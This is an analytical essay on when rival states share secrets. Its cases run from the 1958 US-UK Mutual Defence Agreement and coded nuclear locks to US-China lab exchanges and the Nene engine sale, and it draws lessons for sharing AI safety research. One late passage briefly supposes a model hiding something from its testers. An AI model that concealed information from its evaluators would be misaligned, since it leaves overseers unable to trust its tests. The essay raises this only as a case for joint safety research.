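In January 1956 the US attorney general ruled that the government could legally negotiate to share nuclear submarine propulsion technology with Britain. By 1957 the Americans also wanted to learn about Calder Hall, where Britain had built reactors that produced both plutonium and electricity. Britain now had a commercial secret of its own to protect, and it insisted that American companies pay royalties if they used the technology.

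Britain could also offer the United States missile bases within range of the Soviet Union. In Bermuda in March 1957, Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed in principle to place American Thor missiles in Britain. The missiles could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States.

In May and June 1957 Britain tested its first thermonuclear designs over the Pacific. They produced disappointing explosions of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and historians have disagreed about whether the devices counted as hydrogen bombs. A redesigned version produced about 1.8 megatons in November, which showed that Britain could build a hydrogen bomb.

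### Sputnik and the 1958 law

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. A country that could put a satellite into orbit could probably send a missile to the United States, so American leaders became more interested in pooling research with their allies. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 10 October to suggest closer cooperation, and they met in Washington two weeks later. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law.

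He did not promise to share everything. On 24 October he told Macmillan that about four applications were so secret that very few people in his own government knew of them. He would share these only if he was satisfied that the Soviet Union already had them, and he thought it knew about two. This is a sensible limit on a rule that keeps named information out of an exchange, because keeping a secret from a friend protects very little if an adversary already has it.

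Eisenhower had long believed that the 1946 Act was a mistake, and Sputnik gave him an opportunity to act. British and American scientists, officers and intelligence officials had also been pressing for more cooperation. The successful British test in November came too late to influence his promise, but it made the new law easier to defend in Congress, since nobody could now say that the United States would be teaching Britain to make a hydrogen bomb from scratch.

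Eisenhower signed the amendments on 2 July 1958. They allowed the United States to share weapon designs, but only with a country that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained that the country had to be able to make several kinds of weapon, with its own laboratories, factories and testing facilities, and that theoretical knowledge and a few tests would not be enough. In practice this allowed sharing with Britain but not with France, which had not yet tested a bomb.

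Like the American policy of 1942, this condition favoured a country that already had a programme, but for a different reason. In 1958 Congress wanted to avoid creating new nuclear powers, and Britain was already one. One objection is that this rewarded a country for building the weapons whose spread Congress feared. Some critics argued that the law encouraged France and others to build bombs, but this is very hard to prove because France had its own reasons for wanting them.

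### The Mutual Defence Agreement

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The current text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), still records that both countries have made "substantial progress". Each must share information they jointly decide is needed for defence plans, training, assessing enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. Each also shares information on weapon design if it decides, after consulting the other, that this is necessary to improve the other's ability to design or make weapons.

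Under the agreement, the two countries may share information only while both belong to an international defence arrangement and contribute substantially to it. The country sending the information must judge that doing so promotes its security without "unreasonable risk". The recipient may not pass the information to a third country without permission, and neither country may transfer a complete atomic weapon. A 1959 amendment allowed them to exchange nuclear materials and allowed the United States to supply non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons.

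British and American weapon scientists first compared their designs in August and September 1958. The Americans described nine of their weapons. When William Cook, a leader of the British hydrogen bomb project, described two British designs, the Americans called a recess. They seem to have been surprised by how much the British knew, especially about boosting, which uses a small amount of fusion to make an atomic explosion more efficient. The Americans used a cylinder for the second stage of a hydrogen bomb, while the British used a sphere because it was easier to calculate with their limited computers.

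Britain soon decided to make its own version of an American warhead, the Mark 28. This saved much work, but engineers had to change the design to meet British safety requirements. Later, British studies of the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile found a significant risk that it would explode too early under certain conditions. Design exchange therefore also let one country's specialists look for dangers in weapons the other had already approved, but they could do this only because they had the design, which no rival would willingly hand over.

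The governments set up joint working groups on particular subjects and met regularly to review progress. But the agreement did not guarantee a steady exchange, because American officials needed presidential approval, called a determination, to share new kinds of information. Frank Panton, a British official who worked on the exchange, recalled that presidents issued no new determinations between 1965 and about 1971. Discussions stopped or kept to subjects covered by earlier determinations, although the agreement remained in force throughout.

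The agreement is still in force. For decades the two governments had to renew the part that covers transfers of materials and equipment, most recently in 2014. In July 2024 they agreed to remove that part's expiry date, so the whole agreement now continues indefinitely. They also made clear that the agreement covers the security of their nuclear facilities and work to reduce nuclear threats.

### Did American secrecy contribute to the Windscale fire?

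On 10 October 1957, the day Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower about Sputnik, workers discovered a fire in a plutonium reactor at Windscale in north-west England. The fire released radioactive iodine, and the government stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms.

Neutrons in a reactor knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy like a stretched spring. If enough energy builds up, it can escape suddenly as heat. Operators can release it safely by warming the graphite so that the atoms gradually move back into place. The Windscale operators were warming the graphite for this purpose when the fire started.

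Britain designed the Windscale reactors in the late 1940s, when American help was scarcest. The Americans had run large graphite reactors since the war, and their data might have led Britain to a different design or better instruments.

The evidence that withheld data contributed to the fire is weak, however. British engineers already knew about stored energy by 1957, having seen an unexpected release in 1952 and carried out several deliberate ones since. The official inquiry, led by the weapons scientist William Penney, mainly blamed the operators' decision to heat the reactor a second time, too soon and too quickly, but also found that the instruments were not good enough to show them what was happening. The American plutonium reactors at Hanford were cooled by water and Windscale by air, so American results would not have transferred directly. To make a convincing case, a historian would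 have to identify an American result that Britain lacked and show that it would have changed the design or the operators' decisions.

There is better evidence that the hope of exchange affected what Britain disclosed after the fire. Macmillan's diary shows that he played down the danger because he feared a full account would alarm Congress and ruin his chance of getting American atomic secrets. Governments that want a partner's confidence have a reason to hide their accidents, even though accident reports are among the safest and most useful things they could share. An AI agreement that made access to research depend on a clean safety record would give governments the same reason.

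## Have rivals shared safety technology with each other?

Rivals have shared safety technology, but mostly when it was simple enough to explain in words. In 1962 and 1963 the United States told the Soviet Union about the coded locks it was putting on its nuclear weapons. In the 1990s the United States refused to give China a more advanced version of those locks, although American weapon scientists were working closely with Russian ones.

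The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain this pattern in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Using archives and 20 interviews, he compares four cases in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power make its weapons safer or more secure. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple device by describing the idea, because competent engineers can work out the rest. A complex device also requires know-how that people pick up by working together, so he expects governments to share one only where engineers from the two countries already have a working relationship.

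If Ding is right, the United States and China could sincerely agree to share an advanced AI safety method and still fail to transfer it, because their researchers would not know each other well enough.

### The Soviet Union hears about coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, it blocks an electrical circuit that the weapon needs to explode. The soldiers guarding the weapon do not have the code, so neither they nor a thief can set it off. The first American PALs, in the early 1960s, were little more than combination locks.

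The United States wanted the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a nuclear war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech. Americans also passed on the idea in a briefing and at a conference. They could do this without showing Soviet engineers a weapon or a blueprint, and knowing that American weapons had locks did not help anyone open them.

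It is uncertain how much the Soviet Union used the idea. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control and might have developed locks anyway. The case is good evidence that the United States was willing to share, but without a Soviet document linking those locks to the shared idea, it is only weak evidence that sharing made anyone safer.

Later PALs are much harder to share. They take longer codes, limit wrong guesses and can disable the weapon. Designers put them deep inside the warhead so that a thief cannot easily wire around them. An American engineer who helped another country install one would need to know how that country's warhead worked, and the advice would reveal something about American warheads.

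### Pakistan gets fences and sensors

After the September 11 attacks, the United States worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It gave Pakistan fences and sensors to protect its nuclear sites, but no permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. The United States could supply fences without knowing what was behind them, but a PAL would have had to fit inside a Pakistani warhead, which would have required knowing details of the warhead's design.

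The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the Americans a legal reason to refuse. It forbids members to help any country outside a recognised group of nuclear powers make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is outside that group. American officials could also worry that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to take more risks with them.

Pakistan had its own reasons to be wary. Ding found that countries sometimes refused safety technology because they feared it contained a hidden off-switch, which in Pakistan's case might have let Washington disable its weapons during a war with India. They also feared that foreign engineers would learn where their weapons were, how well they were guarded and how they might fail.

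Suppliers have a hard time reassuring recipients that a device contains no hidden off-switch, and the more complex the device is, the harder it is for the recipient to check. The supplier could hand over the complete design, but that might help an attacker defeat the supplier's own locks. Chinese and American companies would have much the same worry about using each other's software to monitor their AI models.

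### Warhead work with Russia

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving Russia with very little money and thousands of warheads to guard and dismantle. With their governments' approval, American and Russian weapons laboratories began doing technical work together directly, in what was called a lab-to-lab exchange. At the end of 1994 the US Department of Energy and Russia's atomic energy ministry signed an agreement on a Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. The agreement extended the laboratories' work to subjects directly related to weapon safety, but they still had to keep to unclassified information, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *What's New* (2017). Ding's Russian case is the two countries' work on monitoring warheads from 1994 to 2007.

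American and Russian scientists became good at helping each other without revealing secrets. In a recollection published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), a Los Alamos scientist says both countries had glued high explosive directly to the core of some warheads, which made them dangerous to take apart. The Americans had found that dimethyl sulfoxide dissolved the explosive, so nobody had to remove it with a hammer and chisel. They had heard from other sources that the Russians had the same problem, so they presented an ordinary paper on the solvent at a joint meeting. The next morning their Russian colleagues called it "indeed a gift" and thanked them.

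Ding describes a related technique called "negative guidance", in which scientists discussed a sensitive feature without describing it. For example, an engineer might warn a colleague that a proposed approach would cause trouble but not explain why. The colleague could then avoid the problem without being told about the secret design that made the approach a mistake.

Negative guidance works best between people with nearly equal knowledge. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so a Russian designer could make good use of a small hint, where a beginner would need the full explanation. It also carries some risk, because an expert who hears enough warnings may work out what the speaker is leaving out.

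The participants' accounts support Ding's view that the working relationship had to come first. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* attributes the exchange to personal trust that the experts had built in earlier joint programmes. Once they knew each other, they could also consult about urgent problems, such as fires near nuclear sites. At a roundtable published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), one participant recalled telling an American official that both countries had to benefit, or there would be suspicion. The participants were proud of the programme and wanted more like it, so their accounts are better evidence of how the exchange worked than of how much danger it removed.

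### China asks for help

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, shows in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was interested in PALs well before the 1990s. Harold Agnew, one of his predecessors, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982, and his hosts asked for help with PALs. Agnew took the request to Washington, but the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

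The legal argument against sharing permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, was weaker for China than for Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a bomb before 1967, so the ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states make weapons does not apply to it. The treaty also forbids giving any country a complete weapon, but that provision does not cover locks. Ding reports that China asked for the technology repeatedly in the 1990s and that the United States still withheld its advanced PALs.

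Meanwhile, Chinese and American weapon scientists were getting to know each other. Chinese designers visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Americans toured Lop Nur in 1990. After a senior Chinese delegation visited the three American weapons laboratories in February 1994, Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy proposing cooperation.

They had concluded that China kept its weapons safe through careful handling rather than safe design. A warhead is "one-point safe" if the explosive around its core can go off by accident at any single point without causing a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese warheads did not appear to meet this standard, and they apparently lacked insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, though Hecker gives no proof.

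These findings were a good reason to help China. They also show that a recipient's fear of exposing its weaknesses is reasonable, since the Americans had learned about flaws in Chinese warheads partly through friendly scientific visits. Three of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in 1990 were connected with foreign intelligence analysis.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the main Chinese weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. Their hosts proposed eight subjects for joint work, mostly basic science such as lasers, accelerators and computational physics. Hecker recommended starting with scientific research, the conversion of defence work to civilian use, nonproliferation and weapons safety. He thought research was the best place to begin because it would build trust for the more sensitive subjects.

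The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards (keeping track of nuclear material), and officials from six departments and agencies supervised it. According to Hecker, most of Washington feared Chinese espionage and China's possible links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The Department of Energy brought in more of its laboratories, and China brought in civilian institutes. Los Alamos lost the close contact it had built with Chinese weapon designers.

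The officials had some reason to be careful. During the week Hecker's group was in Mianyang, the laboratory conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without the visitors knowing. The Chinese had told them that China needed a few more tests to make its weapons safer. Hecker cites Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the October test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which would eventually let China put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 demonstrated insensitive explosives, so the safety explanation was true but incomplete. An AI company could also mention only the safety benefits of an experiment that improved both the safety and the performance of its models.

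Despite the programme's limits, the two sides held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 they spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine several technologies to guard and account for nuclear material.

### The Cox Report

The exchange ended because of a congressional investigation. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether American companies had helped China improve its missiles by launching satellites on Chinese rockets. In October the committee extended its investigation to the nuclear laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles.

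The committee's classified report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American warheads. It also accused China of using the lab-to-lab programme to gather intelligence, according to Brandt and Hecker (2023) in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*.

An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts between the laboratories, because it thought these contacts could be valuable for safety. Scholars at Stanford University found that the Cox Report had some important facts wrong and drew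 some unwarranted conclusions.

The stolen secrets probably did not come from the formal programme. The informant came forward in 1995, the year the two countries' steering groups started meeting, and joint projects began only in 1997. The secrets could have come from earlier visits, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for most of the period and is defending his own record, although the dates support him.

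After the report, American agencies strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapon scientists, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories. By late 2003, both sides were interested in resuming contact. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get his government to agree that it had been legal but not beneficial. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then gave up.

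The wording mattered because the Cox Report had hurt people in China too. Hu Side, a former director of the Mianyang laboratory, told Hecker that it had damaged him and Qian personally. Many people in China believed the report and snickered at the scientists who had built the country's bombs. The scientists were hurt that even their family and friends seemed to believe it. The government tried to help by giving the scientists medals at a gala.

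The Chinese weapons laboratory mostly stayed out of the cooperation after that, but civilian institutes kept working with the Americans. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing, and Hecker believes that some of what the civilian institutes learned also reached the weapons laboratory.

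Between 2014 and 2020, a Stanford programme found another way to avoid arguments about technology transfer. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could by then build whatever security equipment it needed. Participants therefore studied how terrorists might attack and what a defence would have to do, and left each country to design its own equipment. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. American and Chinese experts still met at the training centre in July 2026.

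### Britain sells jet engines to the Soviet Union

Britain's sale of Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947 is a problem for Ding's argument. The Nene was military rather than safety technology, but it was complex, and Soviet engineers copied it without an established partnership with British engineers.

In spring 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene engine and its smaller Derwent, along with the right to manufacture both. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow warned that a refusal could harm relations and cost Britain the chance to buy Soviet timber. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told Attlee that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years. "How mad we are!" he said at one meeting. The Air Ministry was less worried because Rolls-Royce was sure it could stay several steps ahead of any customer.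 Attlee approved the sale. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West* says he was keen to improve relations with Moscow.

The British government tried to sell the engines without revealing how to make them. It classed the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them, a minister explained in a debate (Hansard, 1953), but the engines themselves were not secret. In September 1946 Rolls-Royce got permission to sell ten Nenes, and fifteen more the following March (Hansard, 1948). It also sold thirty Derwents. The Soviet Union got a little more than the engines themselves, because two of its inspectors checked their final assembly, testing and packing in 1947 (written answer, Hansard, 1948).

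By October 1949 Soviet factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the Nene, and the MiG-15 fighter it powered had reached front-line squadrons. This was less than three years after the first delivery, at the fast end of Bevin's estimate. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1951), British specialists later examined parts of engines captured in the Korean War and confirmed that the engines were copies, some modified to give more thrust.

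The Soviet engineers still had to work some things out for themselves. MAPS Air Museum (2024) mentions early metallurgy problems in the first Soviet version, the RD-45, which led to an improved engine, the VK-1. An engineer can measure the shape of a finished turbine blade but can't as easily tell how the maker treated the metal. In the 1953 debate, the Labour MP George Wigg argued that this sort of know-how was the real secret and that the Soviets could not get it even by buying the engine, but they seem to have found enough of it on their own.

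It is less clear how much time the sale saved them. Austin Low, the Conservative minister who answered Wigg, said Britain's lead in this type of engine had shrunk from about five years to three or less. He was attacking the other party's decision, and such estimates are rough at best. By 1954 the Soviet Union had also built powerful engines of a newer type without a Western one to copy, so it would probably have produced a good fighter engine eventually. But by 1951 the MiG-15 was fighting British and American forces in Korea, so even a two-year delay would have mattered.

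The sale also angered Britain's main ally. Robert Lovett, the American under secretary of state, warned the British ambassador that another sale could affect "other matters" between the two governments. Britain was then trying to get atomic information from the same American officials. Britain could face the same problem today if it gave China AI research that Washington considered sensitive.

### Was it complexity or politics?

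Ding's four cases fit his argument, but most of them also fit simpler political explanations:

| Case | What the United States shared | Were the engineers already working together? | Political explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | The idea of a simple PAL | No | Sharing the idea cost almost nothing |
| China, 1990s | Ways to guard nuclear material, but no PALs | A little | Washington feared espionage |
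| Pakistan, after 2001 | Fences and sensors, but no PALs | No | The treaty forbade more, and Pakistan feared an off-switch |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Joint work on monitoring warheads | Yes | Washington feared losing track of Russian warheads |

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the United States is the supplier in all of them and Ding chose them himself. Only the Russian case involved successful cooperation on a complex technology, and it took place when Russia was unusually weak and the American government unusually eager to help.

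The Chinese case best supports a political explanation. By late 1994 the scientists had visited each other's laboratories and wanted to do more together. Hecker blames officials in Washington for narrowing the programme and the Cox Report for ending it. The lack of a close working relationship may therefore have been a result of American political decisions rather than the reason China got no PALs.

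Hecker's account also partly supports Ding. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science because he thought the two sides had to trust each other before they could discuss weapons safety. Even a willing government might therefore have needed several years before it could share an advanced PAL. Ding could still be right about what would have happened if Washington had agreed to share, even if politics explains why it refused.

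Complexity alone does not seem to make close cooperation necessary. The best test would be a case in which both governments approved the transfer of a complex technology but the engineers did not know each other. None of Ding's cases fits this description, but the Nene sale comes close, and the Soviet Union succeeded in copying the engine.

The Nene was easier to copy than a PAL would have been because it was a complete machine. Soviet engineers could take one apart, run another on a test stand and compare their own version with the original. They also already had an aircraft that needed a better engine. An advanced PAL works only as part of a particular warhead, so engineers have to adapt it to a design that the warhead's owner wants to keep secret. AI safety tools probably differ in the same way. A developer can send a rival a finished set of test questions as a file, but a method for monitoring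 a model's internals may need to be adjusted by people with access to that model's weights.

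## When does reciprocity keep an exchange going?

A country that shares a secret with a rival may get other information in return, as British and American radar scientists did. It may get something else it needs, such as the factories Britain wanted when Tizard made his open offer in 1940, or the uranium the United States wanted in 1948. Or it may become safer because its rival has fewer accidents.

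A rival can accept a secret and send back no information or uranium, so an exchange that depends on getting information or goods in return needs some reason for the rival to keep reciprocating. The rival can't withhold the safety benefit in the same way, because preventing an accident protects both sides.

### When do competitors tell each other the truth?

In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of two competitors who take turns sharing ideas. He wanted to explain why engineers at rival Silicon Valley firms, or fund managers in the same city, would tell each other anything useful.

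In the model, firm A has an idea that lowers the cost of making a product. If A explains it honestly to firm B, B has a probability *p* of thinking of an improvement, which it can explain to A in turn. They continue until one of them runs out of ideas. If A keeps quiet or tells B something false, B can't improve on the idea and A never hears the next one.

Each idea saves a fraction *b* as much as the one before. The firms compete for a share *θ* of their customers and have the rest to themselves. A firm profits from the customers they compete for only if its costs are lower than its rival's.

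Suppose A's latest idea saves an amount *D*. If A keeps the idea secret, it earns an extra *θD* from the contested customers, but the conversation ends. If A shares the idea, it gives up that *θD* but can expect later ideas worth *D* × *pb*/(1 − *pb*) in total. It profits from those on the customers it has to itself, a share of 1 − *θ*. Sharing is at least as good as secrecy when

(1 − *θ*) × *pb*/(1 − *pb*) ≥ *θ*, which simplifies to *pb* ≥ *θ*.

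If each firm has a 50 per cent chance of improving on an idea, and each idea is worth 95 per cent of the one before, *pb* is 0.475. The firms can then talk honestly as long as they compete for no more than 47.5 per cent of their customers.

Honest exchange also requires that B need A's idea to come up with its own. If B could think of its next idea just as well alone, A could lie and still receive B's ideas, because B would discover the lie only after the conversation was over.

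Starting a conversation is harder than continuing one. A firm with many ideas has to give a newcomer all of them in the hope of getting one more. In Stein's example, where neighbouring firms compete for a tenth of their customers, a firm would start talking to a newcomer if it had six ideas or fewer, but not if it had seven or more. The Americans were in a similar position at the end of 1942. They would have had to hand over everything they had learned about producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and Britain could have offered only an occasional improvement.

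Under Stein's condition, the United States and China are unlikely to exchange capabilities. If each regards almost any gain by the other as a loss, *θ* is close to 1, and no realistic chance of a reply is high enough to meet the condition. But *θ* can differ by subject. The two governments may compete fiercely over model performance and hardly at all over how to record an accident.

### What rival steel firms traded

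Competitors do exchange secrets. In research first published in 1987, the economist Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap instead of iron ore. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports interviews with managers at 11 of these firms: the four largest, six picked at random from a list, and Quanex, which other managers had described as unusual.

Every firm except Quanex said it routinely traded secret production know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment. Nobody kept accounts or insisted on an immediate return, but managers thought carefully about whom to help. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much the firm shared depended on what the other side knew, and that the exchange "must be reciprocal". Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the other firms,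 though some of those firms disagreed.

Von Hippel explains this with a comparison. Let *R* be what a piece of know-how earns for a firm when a rival has it too, and let *E* be the extra it earns when the rival doesn't. If two firms each have one secret and swap them, each earns 2*R*. If they keep their secrets, each earns *R* + *E*. Trading therefore pays when *R* is larger than *E*.

Most know-how meets this condition because a competent engineer could work it out alone, given time and money. But some is too valuable to share. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape. For comparison, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make in 1981. The firm lost this advantage when its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

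The value of a secret can also change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely with rivals, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once somebody had won it. This is because rivals normally have time to solve a problem themselves, but not in the weeks before a bid.

The study is small, and von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their own trading, although their detailed accounts agreed with one another. A steel firm also has much less to fear from its competitors than a government does. If Washington or Beijing believes that a short lead in AI could decide the contest, it will behave like the aerospace firms before a bid, except that nobody knows when this contest will end. Safety may still be an exception. Von Hippel says rival chemical companies might all benefit from sharing information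 about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic chemical.

### A simple test

A government can combine the three returns in one comparison. It should share if

*s* + *p* × *g* > *c*,

where *s* is its own safety gain, *p* is the chance that the rival gives something in return, *g* is the value of that return and *c* is the cost of making the rival stronger. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the terms work together.

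| What the country would share | *s* | *p* × *g* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic data, early 1943 | 0 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 3 | 1 < 3: keep it |
| The same data, once Britain holds uranium | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 3 | 9 > 3: share it |
| A simple permissive action link (PAL) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 > 1: share it |
| An AI safety method that also raises performance | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 < 6: keep it |

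The atomic data are equally sensitive in both cases, and only the expected return changes. The real bargain was better for the Americans than this example suggests. In 1948 they got the ore in exchange for information on a list of subjects that excluded weapons, so they gave up much less than the 3 assumed in the example.

A simple coded lock is worth sharing even if the rival gives nothing back, so the United States could tell the Soviet Union about its locks without negotiating for something in return.

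The AI method narrowly fails, even though sharing it would make the giver safer. The giver could change the result by leaving out the part that raises performance, or by getting a return worth more than 2 instead of 1. The giver should also ask how soon the rival would discover the method alone. If that would take only a few months, the giver loses only those months of its lead by sharing, and *c* may be much lower than it first appears.

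The safety gain depends on whether the rival uses what it receives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that other states would probably adopt a solution to the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) if one state found and shared it. It also argues that sharing such work signals a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. If the rival believes the signal, *p* rises too. But the rival may equally suspect that the gift contains a hidden off-switch, as some countries suspected of nuclear safety technology.

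### Does safer technology make rivals bolder?

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation, and it could make *s* negative. If a country helped its rival build safer AI, the rival might then use AI for things it had previously considered too dangerous.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries racing to use a risky technology. Each can use it now or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version improves a country's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both countries.

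In one of their examples, losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster, and one country starts behind. If each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster, both countries use it at every stage. If the chance is slightly higher, there is a stable outcome in which the country behind waits. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from just above 17 per cent to just below could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the country behind would stop waiting.

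The danger is greatest when a country is holding back its most powerful system out of fear and the safety improvement is small. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have been reluctant to use in case they kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. A small improvement might persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough to use when they were still quite dangerous.

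If a country would use its most powerful system anyway, making that system safer only reduces the risk. Greater hostility makes countries more willing to use such systems, so in the model safety help reduces risk more reliably between bitter enemies than between milder competitors. A large safety improvement can also outweigh the extra risk-taking it encourages, which is a reason to wait before sharing some results.

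*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supports both the objection and the reply. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

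Let *v* be the speed of safety progress, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. Let *α* measure how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk of disaster, *h*, is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety:

- The firms can keep to a safe pace together only if *h* is at least (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*).
- Racing remains a stable outcome as long as *h* is no more than (1 − *v*)*α*.

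Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If *h* is 0.9, the firms might race or might slow down together. If a shared safety result cuts *h* to 0.4, they can no longer sustain a safe pace, and the objection is correct. But if the same result also raises *v* to 0.7, the lower limit falls to 0.3, and a safe pace becomes possible again.

Sharing a safety result may therefore encourage a race if the result only makes accidents rarer, but it makes restraint easier if the result speeds up further safety research. Faster safety research still doesn't guarantee restraint, because in this model racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as AI.

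Withholding help also carries a risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links being behind to unsafe choices, and it cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning. A losing rival may therefore neglect safety whether or not anyone shares safety research with it.

These models show that risk compensation is possible, but they can't show how strong it would be between Washington and Beijing. It seems a minor concern for an incident-reporting format or for safety improvements to systems that millions of people already use, but it is a serious concern for a method that would lead a general to trust an AI system with decisions he now makes himself.

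### What could the United States and China offer each other?

Because China is slightly behind in AI, the United States would usually expect to give more than it received if the two countries traded capabilities research. American officials would therefore have the same reason to refuse as they had with Britain in 1942.

A country's ability to offer useful safety information depends less on whether it is ahead, because its companies are the first to see how their own systems fail. An American company can't easily learn how a Chinese model misbehaved in a Chinese factory or hospital unless somebody there reports it. China could offer such reports, and because several of its leading companies publish their models' weights, it could also describe how people misuse models that anyone can download.

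The United States could warn China about problems that appear first in the most powerful systems. Chinese developers might otherwise meet the same problems some months later, unprepared. The United States would benefit too if the warning prevented an accident that spread beyond China.

Each side could also test the other's findings. If American researchers found a sign that a model was hiding something from its testers, Chinese researchers could look for the same sign in differently trained models and report the results. Stein's model favours this kind of exchange because the Chinese researchers couldn't run their test without an honest account of the American result.

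But test results can reveal capabilities as well as safety problems. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that competitors who learn each other's capabilities may race less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. China seems to be only slightly behind, so a harder race is a real worry. Sharing a test without the scores would avoid most of this problem.

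### Could chips play the part of uranium?

In 1948 Britain was behind the United States in atomic research but held uranium that the Americans needed. Today the United States leads in AI and also controls exports of the best chips, so it would be giving China chips in return for information or restraint. This would do the United States much more harm than giving up uranium did Britain, because the chips would strengthen its main rival, while the uranium strengthened Britain's main ally.

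Chinese companies still want advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, as President Trump left to meet President Xi, the US government restricted exports of these chips to overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train models in such centres, in countries including Malaysia and Thailand, and that the rule will hurt these companies. China promised to take "necessary measures" (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*).

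MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that the Chinese government doesn't want to depend on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He says it would rather accept weaker chips while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers improve. If he is right, American chips will lose value as a bargaining tool each year, much as Britain's early lead in atomic research did.

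Even a payment that China wanted might not work. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why a leader has trouble paying a competitor to stay out of a race. If the leader pays everything at once, the competitor can take the payment and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the competitor to catch up. The competitor can foresee this and will refuse the deal.

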